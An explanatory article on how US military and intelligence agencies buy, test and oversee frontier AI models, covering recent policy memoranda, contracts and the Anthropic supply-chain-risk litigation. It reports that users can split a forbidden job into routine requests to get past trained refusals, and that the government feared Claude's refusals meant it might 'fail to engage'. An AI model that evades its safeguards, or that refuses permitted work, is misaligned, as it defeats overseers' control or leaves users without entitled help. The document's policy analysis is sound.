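# Military and intelligence agencies as buyers and overseers of advanced AI

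## National security agencies and the makers of advanced AI

National security agencies (a state's armed forces, defence ministry and intelligence services) buy advanced artificial intelligence for planning, logistics, intelligence analysis and fighting. Some also oversee it. They test new systems for danger and occasionally help decide when others may use them. In both roles, agencies depend on private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which build the most capable systems.

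This is a new position for a defence establishment. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which set out US policy and which officials call NSM-25, President Joe Biden credited national security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. But he acknowledged that the recent leap in AI had happened mostly outside government, and that the private sector held much of the computing power and expertise behind it. An agency that pays to use an AI model (a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot) knows only what the company tells it and what it can find out by testing, so it understands the model less well than it would a reactor it had developed itself.

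In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate views of where this leaves the United States. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking service. He describes the US government as buying more advanced AI than almost anyone, though it had no hand in the design, could not build an equivalent and would find it hard to give up.

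An agency has to rely on outsiders both for the use of an AI system and for knowledge of what the system does. A contract lets the agency use the system but doesn't necessarily provide much of that knowledge.

The dependence has limits. President Donald Trump's current policy, set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), allows agencies to customise commercial models or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also requires them to buy from several suppliers at once. Nguyen sees the policy as a way to gain leverage over firms that the government cannot outbuild, by offering them large contracts and threatening to terminate them.

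### Models, safeguards and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Biden's memorandum defines the term slightly more fully, as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) or similar assessments. Both definitions are relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing if a competitor releases a better one.

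Companies release their models with safeguards, which are training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests, such as one for help breaking into a power company's computers. Safeguards make testing harder because when a model refuses to write an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have written one.

An evaluation measures how well or how often a model does something, using tasks, conditions and scoring that the tester fixes in advance. Models can refuse test tasks, so developers frequently give government evaluators versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models, described this practice in a May 2026 announcement.

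Officials use the word "evaluation" both for testing whether a model could do serious harm in the wrong hands, for instance by speeding up the design of a biological weapon, and for testing whether it is good enough for a particular government job. Under Biden's memorandum, the Commerce Department's centre and some other agencies were responsible for assessing the danger, while each agency that wanted to use a model for national security had to judge for itself whether the model suited the purpose. A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other, since a system too weak to help an attacker may also be too weak to help an intelligence analyst.

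The Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11. These networks carry secret information and have no connection to the public internet. Staff cannot use them to open a company's website, so the model has to run inside the network.

The largest published user numbers, however, come from ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that opened in December 2025, offers staff commercial models for unclassified tasks such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used it within nine months. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*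 that the whole department previously had perhaps 80,000 AI users.

### Information, access and authority

An agency can hold three things in relation to a model, and much confusion about government oversight of AI comes from treating them as the same thing.

- Information is knowledge of what the model can do, how it fails and what its maker plans to do with it. An agency can get this from a briefing or a company's report as well as from its own tests.
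- Access is the ability to run the model. It comes in grades, from a chat window on an office computer, through an installation on a classified network, to an unreleased version without safeguards.
- Authority is the power to make a company or another agency act: to hold back a release, end a contract or stop using a product.

The agency that tests a model does not necessarily decide what happens to it, as the US government's action against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, showed in mid-2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities at issue. His office also seems to have tested the model itself days before it went offline, but it had no authority over the decision. The Commerce Department formally decided to block the models through export controls, though by Transformer's account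 the real contest was among senior officials, business leaders and other people the president listens to. CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on that contest.

Some of that account rests on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't easily check how much weight anyone gave the tests. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings. People with authority could therefore act on a model without running it or reading any test results, and those who had run it and read the results could only advise them.

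Having access to a model without knowing much about it is even more common, and usually involves routine work. A logistics officer who drafts a supply request on GenAI.mil is using a commercial model, but does not need to know how it performs when asked to attack a network. The department that provides the platform should know more, but how much more depends on its testing, because buying access does not by itself provide that information.

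### Which US bodies buy, test and compel

The Defense Department is the main military buyer. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War, a secondary name under an executive order. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the deployment of AI across the department. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the department as saying the office is responsible for getting these tools to "warfighters at speed and scale". The office supports the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together intelligence and a picture of the battlefield for commanders. Stanley runs the office, and his post has reported since August 2025 to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

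In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and on 13 November the department renamed its AI office accordingly. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the change alters no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human beings in general. The renaming coincided with a loss of public information. The office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was in charge of the Maven programme.

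The NSA is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency. It oversees frontier models mainly by testing their cyber abilities, meaning how much they could help someone find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Biden's memorandum told the agency's AI Security Center to build up rapid classified testing of these abilities. Trump's Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), went further and had the NSA's director decide which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". The term is narrower than "frontier model" because it depends on cyber ability alone, and a company may be unable to predict from public benchmarks whether its model will qualify.

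The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 organisations that make up the US intelligence community, including the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency. NSPM-11 requires the director, the Defense Secretary and other agency heads to revise their purchasing procedures so that their staff quickly get the newest models from several vendors. It also requires the director to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI. Jay Clayton, who holds the post, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include Michael from the Defense Department.

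CAISI tests models but does not buy them for military or intelligence use. It is a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and was founded under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, all five major US frontier developers had voluntary testing agreements.

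CAISI's position has weakened since then. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Hindustan Times's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had no permanent head. It was allocated $10 million a year. Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also quotes critics who fear for the centre's independence, because the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Others thought the closer tie might bring the centre more prominence and money.

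None of these testing roles lets an agency force a company to hand over an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and companies choose whether to grant the government early access. Companies cannot, however, opt out of the NSA's power to label a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA bases the label on a classified benchmark that a company can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026).

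The government's powers to compel AI companies come from other parts of the law and concern contracts, supply-chain risk and exports. Under NSPM-11, the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Defense Department can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, a finding that the supplier endangers national security systems, which restricts the use of its products in government work. The Commerce Department controls exports. These powers can seriously harm a company, but the threat of losing government business matters most to companies that want it, and export controls are an imprecise way to respond to a test result.

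Because different bodies hold different powers, the government can treat one company in contradictory ways at the same time. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. In May, while Anthropic's products were being removed from the department's systems, the company had a newly renegotiated agreement to give CAISI, another part of the government, early access to its models.

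### US policy since 2024

Three presidential documents set the framework.

- 24 October 2024: Biden issued NSM-25 to speed up the use of AI for national security while setting rules for its safety, its testing and the protection of civil rights.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409 to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and to give the government a voluntary early look at the models most capable of them.
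- 5 June 2026: Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, to get the most advanced models into military and intelligence use faster and to stop suppliers from switching off or altering systems that the agencies rely on.

The early-access arrangement under the executive order took another two months, and the White House declared it final on 3 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House released neither the document nor the testing measures, and gave no date for companies to start using the framework.

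How sharply this breaks with the Biden years is debatable. The White House presented NSPM-11 as a clean break from a memorandum that it said had burdened the adoption of AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who contributed to the same piece as Nguyen, finds more continuity than change in the policy itself, especially in holding human commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. Nguyen sees a larger shift in testing, from a civilian standards body to the security agencies themselves.

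NSM-25 only partly supports Nguyen. It made the Commerce Department's centre the main point of contact for companies, but it also gave classified cyber testing to the NSA and nuclear testing to the Energy Department, so the security agencies already had a role in testing. The bigger change is in the balance between them and the civilian centre, which did not get the job of deciding which models count as covered and lost its freedom to publish.

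The two documents of June 2026 are also in slight tension. NSPM-11 calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay". The executive order, issued three days earlier, allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. These provisions are compatible on paper, since agencies could use a model while they examine it. But the Defense Department and the NSA have duties under both documents, and an official who badly wants to use a model may be less inclined to look for reasons to hold it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that early government review may miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model are too narrow, or the review period is too short.

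## How agencies buy AI systems

Only a small number of testers get early access. Most military and intelligence staff use models that their agency has bought, and several parties handle a purchase before staff can use the model.

### From a stated need to a working tool

An agency normally starts by writing down what it needs, but the Defense Department gave less detail when it bought frontier models. In the summer of 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired four companies to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out a chain of actions instead of only answering questions. The office said in its announcement (CDAO, 2025) that the agents would be for "a variety of mission areas" but did not name any. Anthropic, one of the four, said it would work with the department to find where AI could help most, then build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on military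 data. Working out the detailed needs during the contract is a reasonable way to buy something unfamiliar, but it leaves the buyer with no fixed requirement to judge the result against.

The contracts themselves were prototype "other transaction agreements", which sit outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by the audit office of Congress, explains that the two sides negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper" instead of taking standard clauses. The department can use such an agreement for a prototype if any one of four conditions holds:

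- at least one participant is a nonprofit research institution or a "nontraditional" contractor, meaning a company that does not typically do business with the government;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it.

AI developers clear this bar easily. Even Microsoft appears in GAO's tables as nontraditional.

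Companies stand to earn the most after the prototype stage. If the department chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it can order full production from that company without holding another competition. Microsoft's production agreement for the Army's augmented-reality headset was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, but the headset had hardware and software problems and the Army scaled the programme back. GAO warns that these agreements can weaken oversight of a contractor's costs. It also found that the department committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 without tracking how many led to standard production contracts.

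Before a contracted model can run on a military network, the department has to authorise its cloud environment at an "Impact Level" that matches the data. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Models for the GenAI.mil platform also need security testing that involves the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, a former defence official said in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). There is so much paperwork that the department is trying out AI agents to write some of it, Edwards reports in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Impact Levels certify that the environment protects users' data, but don't measure the accuracy of the model's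 answers.

Someone then has to install the model inside the network. For classified work, this usually means putting a copy in a cloud company's secure data centre. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers, runs on Amazon Web Services.

The next step is integration. A chat window is of limited use to an analyst whose material sits in other systems, so a contractor such as Palantir connects the model to those systems and to the screens people already use. This step can matter more than the contract with the developer. By March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had held the same kind of award as Anthropic for months, yet only Anthropic's models were working on classified systems. Metz, in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, attributes this to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations.

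### What the 2025 awards committed

OpenAI won the first of the four awards in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won the others on 14 July. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the department could spend at most $800 million in total. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the department would spend that much only if it exercised every option on all four agreements, which it was not obliged to do.

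An agreement's ceiling is the most the buyer may pay under it, and an obligation is the money the buyer has legally committed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page of federal contract data on the OpenAI agreement, lists an obligation of $1,999,998 at the time of award. HigherGov's pages for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) list the same figure. So does EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) for the fourth award, which went to a company called AIQ Phase. This is apparently xAI's contracting arm, since the date matches and the agreement number is the next in the series. The four obligations total $7,999,992, or about one per cent of the combined $800 million ceiling.

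By the end of March 2026, the OpenAI agreement's listed value had risen by only one dollar, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. When the award was announced, Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with big Pentagon technology contracts that spread a very large total over many years and guarantee only a small fraction of it. The later figures make the OpenAI agreement look much like those contracts.

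These records don't capture everything the department pays the four companies. The data for Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, and other offices buy separately. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 and committed all of it at once. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 W519TC25FA214* lists a $3.7 million order for Google, which drew a single bid, under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the department's main cloud contract. Each of these little-known orders committed more money than the opening payment on a "$200 million" award. The 2025 awards mainly gave the department a working relationship with four developers and the option to buy much more from any of them without a new competition.

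### From prototypes to a standing service

GenAI.mil turned the frontier model from a project into an everyday office tool. It opened with only Google's Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's dispute with the department over permitted uses kept Claude off the platform. The Navy made GenAI.mil the required platform for this kind of work and told its commands to move over by the end of April.

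The department's best example of a benefit comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In May 2026, the department told Congress that nine writers had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months. The saving depends on the department's own estimate of the usual time, and the department gave no comparison of quality.

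The user numbers are weaker evidence than they look because they count everyone who has ever used the platform, including some people who had little choice. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that he refuses to see any work his team hasn't run through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home, where he says he does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed the lack of an API, the connection that lets other software call a model, and said he could not build agents or use the model inside his inbox. The department had announced hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by May. Both accounts may be right if most of those agents are simple customised chatbots.

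The agreements of 1 May 2026 extended the same idea to classified networks. The War Department's first announcement listed seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later, and the current text of the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight. Until then, Claude was the only model from the four original developers in the department's classified workflows.

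The change that day was mostly in which companies were eligible. Some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, according to a spokesperson in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the department gave neither prices nor dates. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Secretary why he had picked Reflection, which had not yet publicly released any model, and requested the full terms of all eight agreements. But the alternatives did come into use, and by 10 September about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael.

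NSPM-11 required the whole national security establishment to take this multi-supplier approach and gave agencies until 3 October to rewrite their purchasing procedures. The White House said the aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The memorandum also requires companies to get the government's approval for any material change to a model that agencies depend on.

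Requiring an agency to approve each material change to a model conflicts with the demand for speed. Commercial customers usually get improvements as soon as the developer releases them. Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, advertised "continuous updates" as a benefit of its Claude offer. An agency that must approve changes first gets a more predictable model but receives improvements later than the public does.

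### Five routes and who controls the model

How much control an agency has over a model depends heavily on how it acquired the model. Three things to check are the weights, updates and logs. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Updates can change how the model behaves. Logs record what users asked and what the model answered. Most of the contracts are not public, so the table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts may differ.

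| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can update the model | Who can see the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the developer (the 2025 awards) | The developer, or a cloud company that runs a copy for it | The developer, within the limits of the contract | The agency, and the developer unless the contract or an isolated network shuts it out |
| Subcontract through an integrator (Claude in Palantir's Maven) | The developer or its cloud host | The developer issues new versions; the integrator decides when to connect them | The integrator, and the agency through the integrator's software |
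| Cloud company or reseller (Google's cloud order, Carahsoft's Claude offer) | The developer or the cloud company | The developer or the cloud company, often automatically | The agency, and sometimes the cloud company; a reseller normally sees none |
| Open-weight model run in-house | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Model customised for government (Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil) | Usually the developer or its cloud host | Usually the developer, on terms it agrees with the agency | Depends on who hosts it |

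The routes overlap in practice. Claude Gov, a customised model, runs on Amazon's infrastructure, and Claude reached many military users through Palantir. An official trying to trace the cause of an odd answer might therefore need help from three companies.

Price is a poor guide to how much control a buyer has over an AI system. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, arranged for all three branches to get Claude for one dollar under a "OneGov" agreement (GSA, 2025). The agreement gave them access to a model that the seller would keep changing.

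Statements about data protection also cover less than they seem to. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its commercial models, but that does not establish which officials or contractors can read a soldier's conversation with the chatbot. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google's 2026 agreement for classified work provides for changes to safety settings and filters at the government's request. An agency without the model's weights may be able to request such changes but not make them itself.

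Running an open-weight model in-house gives an agency the most control. It can freeze a version for years, retrain it on secret data and keep every log, and no supplier can take the model away. Michael wanted the May agreements to include open models for this sort of diversity, and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a maker of them. But the agency also has to find computing power, fix faults and notice when the model has fallen behind, which a developer would otherwise do. Having the weights lets the agency run any test it likes, but the weights don't show how the developer trained the model or why it behaves as it does.

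### What a buyer learns

An agency that uses a model every day learns things that outside testers cannot easily find out, such as how well the model handles the agency's own forms, jargon and half-finished databases. Michael said in September that people working in Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than both. Buyers should have this kind of information, but his account is weak evidence, because he gave no scores and was defending a migration he had championed. Users also notice speed immediately, but may not discover a fluent wrong answer for weeks, if ever.

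The department's May announcement gave only counts of users, prompts and agents, and a general statement about tasks taking days instead of months. It is unclear whether the department has firmer evidence. In July, Warren asked how it decides which model suits a given use and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy.

An agency learns almost nothing from ordinary use about abilities that its staff have no reason to try, such as attacking a network. It also learns little about training, including the data used and the faults the developer found and patched, and it does not learn what the developer has built but not released. Some of what it does learn about the released model may be outdated after the next update.

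Agencies can use contracts to get some of the information they lack. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* quotes Pentagon AI contracts that have companies help forecast the risks of coming models "to avoid strategic surprise". Anthropic likewise promised to exchange performance data and help anticipate how adversaries might use AI. These are sensible requests, but their value depends on the company being frank, because an agency can't check a forecast about a model it has never run. It is also hard to know how much forecasting the Pentagon got for its two million dollars per company.

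### One supplier or several

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had quarrelled with the model's developer. He argued that the leading developer changes every month or so, and that a military that can use only one model is stuck if that model falls behind.

The removal of Claude showed the difficulty of depending on a single supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, but the department did not confirm until October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still being used for intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran, the week before the October statement, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools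 after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the delay as a sign that these models "are not just plug and play".

Having several suppliers would have softened that blow. Kahn sees a second benefit, because people who can put the same question to different models learn faster that the models differ and where each one goes wrong. Having several suppliers also gives the buyer bargaining power. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its conditions. She counts this against the agreements, though a hard-nosed buyer might see it as an advantage.

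Using several suppliers adds work because every extra model needs its own security approval, connections and tests. Suppose an agency uses AI for ten kinds of task, and each supplier issues four significant updates a year. Retesting every task after every update takes 40 rounds of testing with one supplier and 160 with four. The agency can save effort by testing each model only on the tasks it currently does, but then the spare model won't be ready to take over if the main one becomes unavailable, which defeats the purpose of having a spare. NSPM-11 orders standard test methods and shared exchanges of data and models, which could spread the work across agencies. The nine-month wait for a second chatbot on GenAI.mil suggests how slow the process was before NSPM-11.

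On this evidence, the case for a second supplier is strong wherever losing a model would interrupt operations. It is much weaker for routine office work, where a few weeks without a model would do little harm and a third or fourth chatbot mostly adds more testing work.

Having many suppliers can also obscure an agency's dependence on a few companies for cloud hosting or for the software that connects models to its data. Not all of the eight companies of May 2026 make rival frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and several models may run on the same company's servers. Until OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft, it could not sell to national security customers through rival clouds such as Amazon's, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Maven has changed its models but kept Palantir. An agency may be able to replace a chatbot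 within a month and still have no practical way to replace the software that connects all its chatbots to its data.

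## Who decides what a purchased system may be used for

An agency that cannot quickly replace a model has to care about which uses its maker permits. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic clashed over two uses of Claude that the company would not allow. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's response and reached opposite conclusions.

### Law, contract and model

A limit on use can sit in the law, in the contract or in the model itself.

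An agency must follow the law whichever model it buys. Congress passes the statutes and courts interpret them, but the Defense Department writes many of the detailed rules itself, including its directive on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. The department can therefore change some of what is permitted without approval from outside the executive branch.

Developers usually set out what customers may do with a model in a usage policy. A contract binds only the parties to it, so if an agency buys through an integrator such as Palantir, the integrator has to accept the policy as well.

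A model's safeguards, which are trained refusals and separate filters, limit its use even if no one reads the contract. But they are crude, because the model's only information is the request itself.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress and the courts; the department, for its own directives | Agency lawyers, inspectors and congressional committees, if they get the records |
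| Contract | The agency and the supplier, by agreement | The agency, and any contractor that can see the logs; usually not the developer |
| Trained refusals | The developer, by supplying a new model | Users notice a refusal; only someone with the logs can notice that a user has got around one |
| Filters | Whoever runs them, sometimes at the agency's request | Whoever receives the filter's records |

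The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in unusual detail how this worked for Claude Gov. The commercial Claude has filters that can intervene when someone asks for something harmful, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score and could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or their scores, and it could not alter or shut down a copy of the model once the department had installed it.

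Anthropic therefore had no way to check whether the military was following the company's usage policy. If an analyst had used Claude to track large numbers of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if someone at the department or a contractor told it, or if the story leaked.

Training a model to refuse forbidden work can't fully prevent that work. A spreadsheet of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, and an analyst can split a forbidden job into many routine requests that give no grounds for refusal.

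### From "any lawful use" to a ban

Anthropic's rules for defence customers were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. For a long time nobody objected, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both prohibitions in force.

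The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake would be. His argument on surveillance was that AI allows things existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended. For instance, agencies can lawfully buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers, but the labour of sifting it used to limit what they could do with it.

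Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth settled the department's position on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

- 24 February: Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
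- 26 February: Amodei refused publicly.
- 27 February: More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal determinations.
- 4 March: Anthropic received his letter. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here".
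- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is so essential the government must compel its supply.

Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

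The last two charges had some basis, though the record leaves it unclear how much. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander might reasonably find that alarming, even though Anthropic meant it as a concession. The other charge came from a remark about an operation that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about legality, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

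### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two different laws that both use the phrase "supply chain risk", so Anthropic had to fight in two places.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
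| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case without a trial because she found the important facts undisputed. By then the government had dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It offered no evidence of such access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and that the company might secretly alter a future version before delivery.

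Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without public criticism. Lin rejected this argument because the same limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and nobody at the department had mentioned a supply-chain designation until the press reported the dispute. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, which might have corrected the department's mistake about how Claude works, and she held that the company did not meet the law's definition of a risk. MeriTalk reported that her order left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

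The appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department gets vital technology during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Their argument depends mostly on the verb "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. The majority considers it manipulation to train Claude to refuse certain tasks, and sees the risk of manipulation as certain because Anthropic does this openly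 and on purpose.

Anthropic answered that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had wrongdoers in mind. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and the law addresses what a supplier does to a product. Katsas readily accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions.

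The majority then had to find that the department had reason to worry about Claude in particular. It cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which the majority thought had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training, Katsas wrote, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes that passage.

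The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. It also held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on AI regulation.

The Claude refusals described in the California record are weak evidence for a fear about weapons. They happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there suggested that the company had acted maliciously.

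The worry about future versions is more serious. The department tests each new model before using it, but testing can't show that a model will never refuse in a situation the testers didn't think of. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas pressed this point at the May hearing, telling Anthropic's lawyer to forget the "kill switch" because the model would still be unpredictable. But every closed model has this problem, as the government conceded in California, and Anthropic stood out because it had told the department no.

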